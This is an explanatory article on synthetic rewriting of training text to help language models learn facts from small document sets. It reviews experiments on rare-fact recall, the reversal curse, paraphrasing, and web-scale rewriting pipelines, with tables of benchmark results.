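# Synthetic rewriting and knowledge-graph expansion of training text, and how well language models learn facts from it

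## The problem of teaching a model the facts in a small set of documents

Large language models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining, a first phase of training on trillions of words of web pages, books and code. Many useful facts, such as the contents of a company's manuals or the plot of a forgotten short story, appear in that text only once or twice, or not at all. A model trained further on a small set of documents usually recalls few of the facts in them, even after going through them several times. In recent years, researchers have instead had a language model write a much larger body of text from the documents (paraphrases, questions with answers, short essays on how two things in a document relate) and trained on that text. They call this approach synthetic continued pretraining or, more loosely, knowledge injection.

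### How a fact gets into the weights

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ in the training text. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that really came next.

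An invented pamphlet, *A History of the Skerrow Light*, contains the sentence "Odile Marsh electrified the lighthouse in 1962." Before training, a model assigns probability to many different years after the words "electrified the lighthouse in". Each training step on the sentence adjusts the weights to make "1962" slightly more likely. After enough steps, the model can recall the year from its weights without seeing the pamphlet. Knowledge that a model can recall this way is called parametric knowledge.

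The loss covers only these tokens in this order, so it directly trains the model to predict "1962" after "electrified the lighthouse in", but not "Odile Marsh" after "Who brought electric power to Skerrow?" Whether a model that learns the first also learns the second is an empirical question, and much of this subject depends on the answer.

Continued pretraining applies the pretraining procedure to an already pretrained model, using new text. Practitioners normally use a lot of it. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2025) listed earlier projects in medicine, law, mathematics and code that used between 15 billion and 620 billion tokens. Their own set of documents had 1.3 million tokens, less than a ten-thousandth of what the smallest of those projects used. Plain continued pretraining, which repeats the documents unchanged, made their model slightly worse at answering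 questions about them.

The alternative to continued pretraining is to put the document in the prompt. The model then answers from that text, and its weights don't change. This works well when the document fits in the prompt and a person or search system has picked the right one, but the model has to process the document again for every question. Continued pretraining requires extra compute only during training, and afterwards the prompt can contain just the question.

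### The task

Yang and colleagues gave the problem a form that later work has largely kept. Call the original documents the source corpus, $D_{\text{source}}$. A procedure $A$ turns it into a larger synthetic corpus:

$$A : D_{\text{source}} \longmapsto D_{\text{synth}}.$$

In practice $A$ consists of a language model, the generator, and a set of prompts that tell it what to write. A target model, which may be the same model as the generator, goes through continued pretraining on $D_{\text{synth}}$. It then answers a set of test questions $Q_{\text{test}}$ about the source corpus without access to that corpus, a task called closed-book question answering. The target model's accuracy is the score of $A$. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also explicitly requires its generator to work from the documents alone, without access to the test questions or their answers. Without that condition,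 a generator could write the test answers directly into $D_{\text{synth}}$.

For the Skerrow sentence, the generator receives the pamphlet and, over many calls, writes texts such as "It was the engineer Odile Marsh who brought electric power to Skerrow in 1962", or a question asking when the lighthouse got electricity, followed by its answer. Another call might produce a paragraph about Marsh and the last keeper, Tom Arkle, who left the rock a year later according to a different chapter. That paragraph would bring together two facts that are many pages apart in the pamphlet. It might also assert that Arkle lost his job because of electrification. If the pamphlet doesn't say this, or doesn't describe Marsh as an engineer, the target model would learn the unsupported claim as readily as the pamphlet's facts. The target model trains on all these texts and is then asked, "In the context of *A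 History of the Skerrow Light*, who electrified the lighthouse?"

Apart from errors and the generator's own background knowledge, the synthetic corpus contains nothing that isn't in the pamphlet. Yang and colleagues therefore find it a little surprising that rewriting helps at all. A natural explanation is that the original documents present the facts in a form that models learn from poorly, mainly because each fact occurs so few times.

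### Why rare facts are the hard case

The standard evidence that language models learn rare facts poorly comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022). For each of thousands of quiz questions, the researchers counted the pretraining documents that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that name both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. The counts are crude, because only a third of the 300 matched documents the researchers read contained enough information to answer the question. Ten counted documents may therefore amount to three or four real statements of the fact.

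Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models do worse on questions with few matching documents because those questions are harder. People given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, the reverse of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after deleting every document matched to a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell steeply on questions that had many matching documents and hardly changed on those that had few, where it was already poor. This is fairly good evidence that having more documents causes better recall.

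Collecting more of the web would not obviously help, because the same facts tend to be rare in different corpora. Across five pretraining corpora, the rank correlation of the document counts was between 0.87 and 0.97. The models in the study improved greatly when given the paragraph that contains the answer, and most on the rarest facts, so reading is not the obstacle. Forgetting is another problem for rare facts. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* found that models forget facts as pretraining goes on, and that more pretraining did not make them significantly better at acquiring and keeping new ones.

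These models are now old, and the newest ones differ in some respects. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) distinguished facts that are missing from a model's weights from facts that the model stores but fails to recall. They tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counted as having encoded a fact if it completed the fact in most of its attempts when shown the original article up to the point where the fact appears. It counted as knowing the fact only if it also answered four questions without the article, two in the direction of the original sentence and two in reverse.

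Google's Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. But when it had to answer without intermediate reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Overall, about 84% of popular facts and 60% of rare ones were both encoded and recalled without reasoning. Reasoning before the answer narrowed the gap in recall from 21 percentage points to 12.5.

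This may not carry over fully to a small set of documents, for two reasons. First, experiments on synthetic text mostly train models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, and models of that size still fail to store many facts. Among Google's small Gemma 3 models, the share of facts not encoded ran from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Second, no model has seen a private document, whereas even an unpopular Wikipedia page is comparatively well exposed. Newer tests use less exposed text. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), for instance, draws 1,094 closed-book questions from low-exposure web text and also checks whether a model can recover the differing accounts that sources give of the same fact.

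### The questions

Most question sets in this field were written as reading tests, for readers who have the text in front of them. Many of the questions don't make sense without it. "Where was he born?" has no answer unless the reader knows who "he" is. Yang and colleagues therefore put the title and author of the article before every question, and the SQuAD questions that Tang and colleagues use carry a topic line with the name of the Wikipedia article. One of them asks by which year Chrysler ended its full-sized luxury model, under the topic "1973 oil crisis". The training text needs to mention the title too. If the generator's rewrites never do, the title in the question is a poor cue for anything the target model learned from them.

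Multiple choice needs a correction of its own. With four options, blind guessing scores 25%. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest, its expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

Before any training on the QuALITY articles, Meta's Llama 3 8B scores 39.49% on the questions about them. By this formula, it would already have learned 19% of the answers. It has probably learned fewer and beats random guessing by eliminating implausible options, so its score before training is a better baseline than 25%.

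The highest score to expect is also below 100%. In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) measured 93.5% accuracy for people who had read the text. Yang and colleagues measured 86.09% for GPT-4 with the article in its prompt. Supplying the right document is called the gold-context condition, and it gives a rough ceiling for how well a model of a given strength could do if it had learned everything in the document.

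The table lists the six main test sets. The untrained scores for QuALITY and Coursera come from Yang and colleagues, and those for SQuAD and MultiHop-RAG come from Tang and colleagues. The other two sets come from *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, in which Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test set | Source corpus | Questions | Score before training | What it can show | What it cannot show |
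|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | 265 stories and articles, 1.3M tokens | 4,609, four options each | 39.5% (Llama 3 8B) | Whether a model took in long texts, including points that need several paragraphs | Whether it could produce the answer with no options in view |
| SQuAD without passages | 200 Wikipedia passages, about 30,000 tokens | 974, short free answers | 31.3% (Qwen2.5-7B) | Recall of facts stated in a short passage | Learning of facts the model had never met |
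| SimpleWikiQA | The Wikipedia pages behind the questions, about 0.1% of Wikipedia | 3,449, short free answers | 7.4% | Recall of obscure facts that pretraining failed to make available | Learning of facts the model had never met |
| FinanceBench | Public companies' financial disclosures | 10,231, with results also given for an information-extraction subset | 3.9% on the subset, 6.0% on all | Recall of specialist facts and figures | On the full set, whether memory or reasoning failed |
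| MultiHop-RAG | 609 articles | Free answers that draw on several articles | 60.9% (Qwen2.5-7B), 73.2% (Llama 3 8B) | Combining facts from different documents | How much came from the articles, given the high start |
| Coursera | 15 lecture transcripts, 124,000 tokens | Multiple choice, varying number of options, sometimes several correct | 48.3% (Llama 3 8B) | Whether a method carries over to technical teaching material | A clean measure of knowledge, since badly formatted answers also cost points |

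QuALITY is the most important dataset here because so many of the comparisons use it. Its question writers read each text in full, and other readers then tried to answer the questions with only 45 seconds' access to the text. On half of the questions, most of these readers answered wrongly, so a quick search is often not enough. Choosing the option that shares the most words with the article gives 26.6% accuracy, which suggests that a model that had learned only an article's vocabulary would gain almost nothing. The drawback is that many questions ask for interpretation, such as what a character fears most, so a wrong answer may come from poor judgement about a story the model remembers well.

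QuALITY's multiple-choice format also makes its scores harder to interpret. Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could pick it from a list. A higher QuALITY score could therefore mean that a model can pick out the right answer but not produce it. SQuAD and SimpleWikiQA require the model to produce the answer, but they draw on Wikipedia, which is in every mainstream model's pretraining data. In Calderon and colleagues' terms, a gain on these tests may come from unlocking a stored fact as much as from storing a new one.

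On FinanceBench, the gold-context condition tests reasoning separately from memory by putting the right document in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B then answers 84.7% of the information-extraction questions but only 44.4% of the full set, so it would miss more than half of the full set even with perfect recall. By contrast, a model could answer one of the MultiHop-RAG questions without having studied the 609 articles, because it concerns the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which was news all over the world.

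None of the six corpora is truly private. To test how obscure the QuALITY texts are, Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 the questions with and without the article. It scored 86.09% with the article and 51.30% without, a gap they judged wide enough to count the texts as unfamiliar. That seems reasonable for measuring improvement, but the stories and magazine pieces are public, and some of the 51% may be memory. Small differences between scores also need caution, because the standard error of a score is about 0.7 percentage points on 4,609 questions, and about 1 point on SQuAD's 974 even at 90% accuracy. Both errors are larger in practice because questions about the same document tend to be answered right or wrong together.

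## Why one wording of a fact is not enough: controlled experiments

When a model answers a question about a real document, it may have learned the answer from that document, from another page in its pretraining data, or from a copy of the question. Researchers who want to isolate the effect of wording therefore invent the facts, so that they can control how often each one appears in the training text, in which words and in which order.

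### The invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, made up 100,000 people, each with a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. In the basic version of the data, each person has one biography of six sentences, which give the attributes in that order. Each sentence follows one of about 50 templates for its attribute. For example, Anya Briar Forger's biography begins with her birth date, October 2, 1996, and ends with her employer's city, Menlo Park, California. Her name appears only in the first sentence, and the others begin with "She".

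The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on all the biographies, going through them 540 times. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half. Fine-tuning taught the model the format of the questions and answers, but it could learn the facts about the other half only from their biographies.

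The model memorized the biographies in the first stage of training. Given the text up to an attribute, it predicted the attribute's first token more than 99% of the time. Yet it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about held-out people. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed with every fine-tuning setting the researchers tried. Reciting a text and extracting a fact from it are evidently different abilities. A model recites by continuing a passage from its opening words, whereas extracting a fact requires producing it after a question that may share only a name with the passage.

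Allen-Zhu and Li then changed the biographies but kept the number of training steps the same, so a person with five biographies appeared in training no more often than a person with one.

| Biographies in the training text | Accuracy on held-out people |
|---|---|
| One per person, same sentence order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One per person, in a random sentence order | 4.4% |
| Five per person in different words, same sentence order | 41% |
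| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five per person in different words, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Shuffling the sentences helped more than rewording them, and the next-token loss suggests why. With a fixed order, the employer always comes after the name and four other attributes, so training only ever improves

$$p(\text{employer} \mid \text{name, birth date, birth city, university, major}).$$

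The four attributes together almost always identify the person, so the model can predict the employer from them without ever connecting it to the name. A question gives only the name, so answering it requires $p(\text{employer} \mid \text{name})$. The birth date, the only attribute that directly follows the name in the fixed order, was also the one the model could sometimes extract, with 33% accuracy. After shuffling, any of the six attributes may come directly after the name.

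To check this, the researchers tested how early in a biography each attribute could be predicted from the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each token. They froze the model and trained a linear classifier on the hidden states at six points in the text. With one fixed-order biography per person, the classifier's accuracy on the employer was about 2%, close to guessing, until the word just before the employer, where it rose to almost 100%. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy on the employer was 99.9% even before the first attribute, when the model had seen little more than the name.

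Replacing every "she" with the full name had a similar effect. With five wordings in a fixed order, the classifier could read the employer at that first point only 5.5% of the time, and full names raised this to 98.1%. In a second test, the model's input was only a name. A classifier's accuracy at reading the attributes from the result closely tracked the fine-tuned model's accuracy at answering questions. A rewrite therefore seems to help most when it puts the name of the thing close to the fact, without the rest of the passage in between.

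Two other results suggest that not every fact needs its own rewrites. When the researchers mixed the questions about half of the people into the first stage of training, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6% with one fixed-order biography each, though the questions made up about 80% of the training tokens. They also added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to a dataset in which everyone else had one. Accuracy on the others rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, though their biographies had not changed. Adding Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect, so the varied text apparently has to resemble the text that the model is to learn from.

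### A fact can be in the weights and still out of reach

The celebrity result leaves open whether the extra text changes how a model stores new facts or only how it finds them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this with invented capitals in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They first trained one model on 1,000 capitals written only as statements ("The capital of A is B.") and another on the same capitals in five forms, including a question and a short entry such as "Capital of A: B." They then trained both models identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

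Both models completed the new statements almost perfectly. The researchers then prompted them with a list item, "- Capital of X:", a form that was not in either model's training data. The model with the varied history gave the right capital for 97.7% of the facts, and the other model gave it for none. The other model still got none right when it was trained four times as long on the new facts.

The second model did have the facts. When the researchers took its hidden state from just before the answer in a successful statement and substituted it into the failing list prompt, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. Even earlier training on countries paired with the wrong capitals raised average accuracy on two unfamiliar forms from 1.2% to 68.1%. The varied earlier training helped less on "X's capital is", where accuracy rose only from 3.9% to 16.5%.

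This seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li, whose fixed-order model seemed not to have linked the facts to the names. The training sentences probably explain the difference. "The capital of X is Y" contains one fact and one name, so the model has nothing else to attach the capital to. A six-sentence biography contains many other words that the model could attach a fact to. Real documents are more like the biographies in this respect, and a model trained on them may have both problems.

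In Jang and colleagues' experiments, 5% exposure to the other forms gave 38.1% accuracy on list prompts, compared with 0.3% for the same exposure to reworded statements. A synthetic corpus that only paraphrases statements as other statements may therefore do little to help a model answer questions.

### The reversal curse

Paraphrases also fall short if they all mention things in the same order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, director of *A Journey Through Time*. For 30 of them, every training sentence gave the name first and the description second. For another 30, the description came first. The researchers wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact, always keeping its order. They also added a third group of celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders, hoping that models would pick up the pattern. They fine-tuned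 GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, and asked it about the first two groups with new prompts.

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The failure also showed in the probabilities the models assigned. Given a description, models of all four sizes tested gave the correct name no more probability than a random name from the training set. Training on "A is B" had not detectably taught them "B is A". Berglund and colleagues suggest that this is because the loss only trains the model to predict B after A. The models could easily reverse a statement when it was in the prompt.

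The effect may also explain gaps in what models know about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent and asked for the child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. The researchers call this evidence tentative because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on.

In the Skerrow pamphlet example, the rewrite "It was the engineer Odile Marsh who brought electric power to Skerrow" changes most of the words but still puts Marsh first. By this account, it would do little to help a model answer "Who electrified the lighthouse?" A rewrite that puts the question before the answer "Odile Marsh" would help much more. The graph model that Yang and colleagues later built also starts from the idea that documents leave out some of the connections a reader could draw.

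Adding training text in the other order largely removes the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) cut each training text into short random segments, reversed the order of the segments, and trained on both versions. The reversed text hardly reads as English, but it helped a 7-billion-parameter model trained on celebrities' names followed by their descriptions. Given a description, the model produced the name 99.0% of the time, up from 0%. The segments have to be long enough to hold a full name. When the researchers reversed biographies word by word, the model could recover last names but not full names.

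A model trained on reversed biographies with names kept whole could name a person from all six attributes 99.0% of the time, but almost never from the birth date alone. The name comes after all six attributes in these biographies, so the model learns to associate it with the whole set. The fixed order of facts again limits recall, this time of the name.

A generator can write the missing direction in ordinary prose. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the celebrity experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Simple fine-tuning gave almost no correct reversals, because the model always chose names it had seen as prediction targets. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model scored close to the maximum. The researchers then had a language model write rephrasings and reversals of the training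 sentences. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set worked about as well as putting the dataset in the prompt. The added sentences in effect spelled out inferences that a model makes easily when the facts are in its prompt.

A different training objective can also help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* reported about 80% accuracy for the model GLM on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared such objectives in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* and found that they work only when training explicitly makes the model predict the entity that answers the reversed question. Even then, the models appeared to store the two directions as separate facts. If so, a synthetic corpus has to state every important fact in both directions.

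### Duplicates and paraphrases during pretraining

The biography experiments used models trained only on biographies, and most of the reversal experiments used short fine-tuning runs. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, researchers added invented passages during the real pretraining of OLMo, an open language model with published intermediate versions. A passage about the fortieth government of Mars, for instance, appeared ten times, once every 100 training steps, either in identical words or in a new paraphrase each time. They tracked the probability the model gave to the correct endings of 1,800 test sentences. Some of these sentences came straight from the passages, some were paraphrases, and some required combining information from several sentences.

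Each encounter raised the probability of the right ending, and it then sank again until the next one. Let $R(t)$ be the share of the total gain in log probability that remains $t$ steps after the last peak. The decline followed

$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1},$$

where a larger $a$ means faster forgetting. In the 7-billion-parameter model after 500 billion tokens of pretraining, $a$ for sentences taken from the passages was 0.25 with duplicates and 0.21 with paraphrases. For sentences that required combination it was 0.20 and 0.15.

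*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* found that models forget facts faster when trained on duplicates than on paraphrases. But duplicates also produced larger immediate gains, even on paraphrased test sentences, and the two conditions reached a similar level by the end of the run. Paraphrases didn't always slow forgetting, either. After 1.5 trillion tokens, the forgetting rate $a$ was 0.21 in both conditions for paraphrased test sentences, and paraphrases did slightly worse on combinations. These results support paraphrasing much less strongly than the rise from 9.7% to 96.6% does.

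Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, think that batch size, the number of text sequences used for each weight update, explains much of the disagreement. Allen-Zhu and Li used 96 sequences per batch, and the OLMo experiment used 2,048. Lee and colleagues trained newer OLMo models on documents published after the models' training data ended, mixed with general text. At a batch size of 64, repeating a document helped for about 20 exposures, after which the model overfitted and got sharply worse on questions that needed inference. With nine paraphrases, it kept improving until about 40 exposures. At a batch size of 256, the difference between repeating and paraphrasing almost disappeared on inference questions, because the additional general text also limited overfitting.

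The explanation is plausible, but this comparison covered only six documents, and the earlier studies differed in more than batch size. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their biographies hundreds of times. The OLMo researchers used only ten repetitions, which is too few to cause overfitting according to Lee and colleagues' own evidence.

Rewriting documents in new genres helped more than paraphrasing them. Lee and colleagues also had a generator rewrite each document as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of forum questions and answers. With 1,024 sequences per batch and equal numbers of training tokens about the documents, a 7-billion-parameter model's multiple-choice accuracy on stated facts rose from 34.3% to 37.2% after training on the originals, 37.5% with paraphrases added, and 42.3% on the new genres alone. The new genres contained the answer phrases less often than the originals did.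 Training on them was less effective, however, at making the model assign a high probability to the documents' own phrases. Later comparisons were designed to test whether diversity itself accounts for such gains.

*Hubble* (2025), which trained a set of models for studying memorization, found a similar tradeoff with paraphrases. Personal details could still be extracted from models trained on paraphrased biographies, but less effectively than from models trained on the originals.

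Varied text may matter more when a model keeps learning new facts. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, 20 invented facts one after another. After the last fact, the model correctly answered 2.9% of questions about the first 19 when trained on repeated statements, and 36.8% when trained on varied examples. Variety slowed forgetting considerably, but most answers were still wrong.

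### From small models to large ones

Experiments on small models and invented text can show that something is possible and what causes it. Allen-Zhu and Li showed that a model can memorize text almost perfectly and still fail to extract facts from it. Because they controlled every sentence, they could trace the failure to how the text was arranged. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reuses their biographies for two reasons. A model cannot work out one fact about a person from the others, so a correct answer reflects recall rather than reasoning. Earlier studies had also found that small models trained on these biographies store and use facts much as large ones do.

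Controlled experiments are a poor guide to how large the benefit will be in practice. A pretrained model has already been trained on many facts in many forms, and the celebrity experiment shows that the benefit of this training can carry over to new facts. In Jang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 60.3% of the list prompts after training on statements alone, while the smaller and older Pythia-410M answered none. Model size can even change whether paraphrasing helps or harms. At small batch sizes, Lee and colleagues found it slightly harmful in a 1-billion-parameter model and helpful from 7 billion upwards.

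Invented facts also tend to be isolated, whereas facts in a real document support one another. When Lampinen and colleagues built a larger set of connected facts about made-up animals and objects, ordinary fine-tuning did produce some correct reversals. A model that has learned "birds include eagles" may infer "eagles are a type of bird" partly because it has also learned that eagles have wings.

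## Rewriting documents as paraphrases, new styles, and questions and answers

The experiments with invented facts suggest that training text should state each fact in varied ways, which real documents rarely do. The simplest remedy is to split the documents into pieces and have a language model paraphrase each piece, rewrite it in another style, or turn it into questions and answers.

### The procedure

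The pieces need to be short because generators leave information out of long ones. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) limited pieces to 300 tokens after noticing that longer passages often lost information. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) saw the same problem while building the NVIDIA pretraining dataset described in *Nemotron-CC*. They gave each prompt its own limit, from 512 tokens for encyclopedic rewrites to 2,000 for condensed ones, and split documents only at line breaks. Splitting can also remove context the generator needs, as when a piece begins with "She" but the name is in an earlier piece. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on its trillion-parameter model, addresses this by preserving some of the surrounding context. The generator rewrites the pieces in order, and software joins the results into one passage.

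The prompt determines what a rewrite may change. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, asked GPT-4 for paraphrases of a paragraph that kept its meaning, facts and rough length but differed from each other as much as possible. Maini and colleagues wrote four prompts, one for each style: very simple sentences for a toddler, good English like Wikipedia's, terse and obscure scholarly language, and a series of questions and answers.

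To produce several versions from one prompt, the generator has to choose its words partly at random. It gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$ and picks that token with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

where $T$ is the sampling temperature. At $T = 1$ the generator samples from the probabilities it learned in training, and a lower $T$ makes it stick more closely to the likeliest words. Su and colleagues used 0.5 and had five different prompts to supply variety. Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, used 1.0, because they wanted up to 40 versions of the same news article. Asking for variety doesn't guarantee it. Ovadia and colleagues changed the random seed for every round of paraphrasing, yet two of the three sample paraphrases they print of a passage on the International Emmy Awards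 are identical.

The raw output needs cleaning. Many rewrites open with a phrase such as "Here's a paraphrase", which a filter has to remove. Su and colleagues also discarded incomplete results and anything shorter than 50 tokens. They shuffled each passage's question and answer pairs and added them to the end of the passage, then trained their target models on the combined text.

The weakest step is checking that a rewrite keeps the original's meaning. Maini and colleagues turned 1,000 originals and their rewrites into vectors with a sentence-embedding model and found that each rewrite lay close to its original. This check catches a rewrite that changes the subject, but a wrong year would barely change the vector. One of their printed samples rewrites a passage from a blog post about turkey burgers. The passage gives no cooking times, but the Wikipedia-style version tells the reader to cook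 the burgers for about five minutes on each side and another two or three under the broiler. The Kimi K2 pipeline compares the meaning of every rewritten passage with its source before training. Su and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify their rewrites.

Here is how three forms might look for a short passage from the invented Skerrow pamphlet.

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Odile Marsh electrified the lighthouse in 1962. The work took eleven weeks, two of them lost to storms, and ended the nightly hauling of paraffin. |
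| Paraphrase | In 1962 the lighthouse gained electric power through the efforts of Odile Marsh. She needed eleven weeks, including two of storms, and afterwards nobody had to haul up paraffin at night. |
| Simple style | The Skerrow Light got electricity in 1962. Odile Marsh put it in. Storms slowed her down. After that, no one had to carry fuel up every night. |
| Questions and answers | Who electrified the Skerrow Light? Odile Marsh. In what year did the Skerrow Light get electricity? 1962. How long did the work take? Eleven weeks. |

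All three rewrites draw on the same few facts. The paraphrase starts with the year and states the fact before the name. The simple version names the lighthouse, which would help with a test question that also names it, but it leaves out the eleven weeks. The questions train the model to produce "Odile Marsh" from a description of what she did, but they leave out the paraffin.

### Rewriting at web scale

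Most of the evidence about rewriting comes from general pretraining, which aims to improve a model overall and draws on a large part of the web. In a method they called WRAP, Maini and colleagues had Mistral-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, rewrite documents from C4, a cleaned web crawl of about 170 billion tokens. They then trained models of 128 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on equal amounts of real and rewritten text.

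The models needed about a third of the compute to match models trained on C4 alone. Perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token, improved on other kinds of text by an average of more than 10% according to the paper's abstract, but about 50% according to its results section. Swapping in synonyms or deleting words at random did far worse than rewriting the text.

Perplexity mostly measures how well a model predicts the style and wording of a text, and a model can improve at that without learning any facts. Maini and colleagues therefore ran five tests of specialized knowledge, such as school science and biomedicine. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% after training on half of C4, 43.5% with all of it, and 45.5% with half of C4 and the rewrites. They still conclude that rewriting only speeds up learning and can't impart new knowledge. That is logical, since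 a faithful rewrite contains no new facts, but these scores are poor evidence for it, because adding rewrites to half of C4 helped more than adding the other half. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions with four options each, every model in the comparison scored between 23.9% and 25.9%, about the 25% expected from guessing.

In a smaller run with 35 billion tokens of C4, adding Wikipedia-style paraphrases lowered the average score on specialized tests from 42.4% to 40.8%, while adding questions and answers raised it to 45.0%. Without one biomedical test, the paraphrases made no difference to the average, and the questions and answers still raised it by a little over a percentage point.

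Su and colleagues scaled this approach up to 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens. They sorted web pages by quality and used Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, to rewrite the worst pages in Wikipedia style to clean them up. The model rewrote the best pages in the same style and also as question and answer pairs, condensed passages, extracts of useful knowledge, and lists of key facts. To test the effect, the researchers trained four 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each.

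| Web text in the training mix | Average of ten tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Includes low-quality pages as they are | 52.5% | 48.2% |
| Same mix, low-quality pages rewritten | 54.0% | 47.1% |
| High-quality pages repeated eight times | 55.8% | 53.4% |
| Four of the eight repeats replaced by rewrites | 56.7% | 53.6% |

MMLU is the best measure of knowledge in the table because models of this size score well above chance on it. Rewriting good pages barely changed the MMLU score, and rewriting bad ones lowered it by about a point. Su and colleagues suspect that the generator introduced some misinformation, but they did not investigate. The rise in the averages comes mainly from tests of elementary science and common sense. NVIDIA still used the method for a later model, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), applying the five prompts to the next quality tier with a newer generator to produce another 2.1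 trillion tokens.

The Kimi K2 report has the experiment closest to the problem of teaching a model particular facts. The experiment uses SimpleQA, a set of about 4,300 short factual questions that OpenAI designed to be hard for language models. The Kimi team further trained an early version of the model on Wikipedia text in three ways.

| Training text | Passes through it | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
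| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewrite of the text | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten different rewrites | 1 | 28.94% |

The last line beats the first by 5.2 points, but 3.6 of those points also appear in the second line, where the model was trained on a single rewrite ten times and had no more variety than with the original. Going from one wording to ten added only 1.6 points, which is not much more than chance variation on a test of this size. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the rewritten text being better to learn from than Wikipedia's own, rather than from more varied wording. The rewritten text may put names closer to facts, and the generator may also have added knowledge from its own training. The report doesn't give the score before this training, so the total learned from any of the three texts is unknown. In production the team rewrote each corpus at most twice, but the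 report doesn't give a reason.

### Which rewrites help most

By 2026 rewriting had become a standard part of pretraining, and researchers had begun to compare prompts under equal conditions. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model from scratch for each prompt, using 21 billion tokens, half of them rewritten and half original. The source text was a high-quality selection of web pages. Training on this text alone gave an average score of 11.8 across 12 tests, compared with 13.8 for DCLM, the best natural dataset they tried.

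| Form of the rewritten half | Average score |
|---|---|
| Math problems with solutions | 15.3 |
| Table plus one question and answer | 14.8 |
| Varied question and answer pairs | 14.6 |
| List of frequently asked questions | 14.5 |
| Tutorial | 14.3 |
| Condensed passage | 13.2 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrase | 13.1 |
| Extracted knowledge | 11.8 |

Paraphrases improved on the source text by 1.3 points, but not enough to match DCLM. Every form that reorganized the content into questions, tables or worked steps did better. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) may help explain why. Its generator both rephrases and reformats text. Without reformatting, a 400-million-parameter model lost 4.6% on world knowledge. Without rephrasing, the notable loss was 4.0% on a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text.

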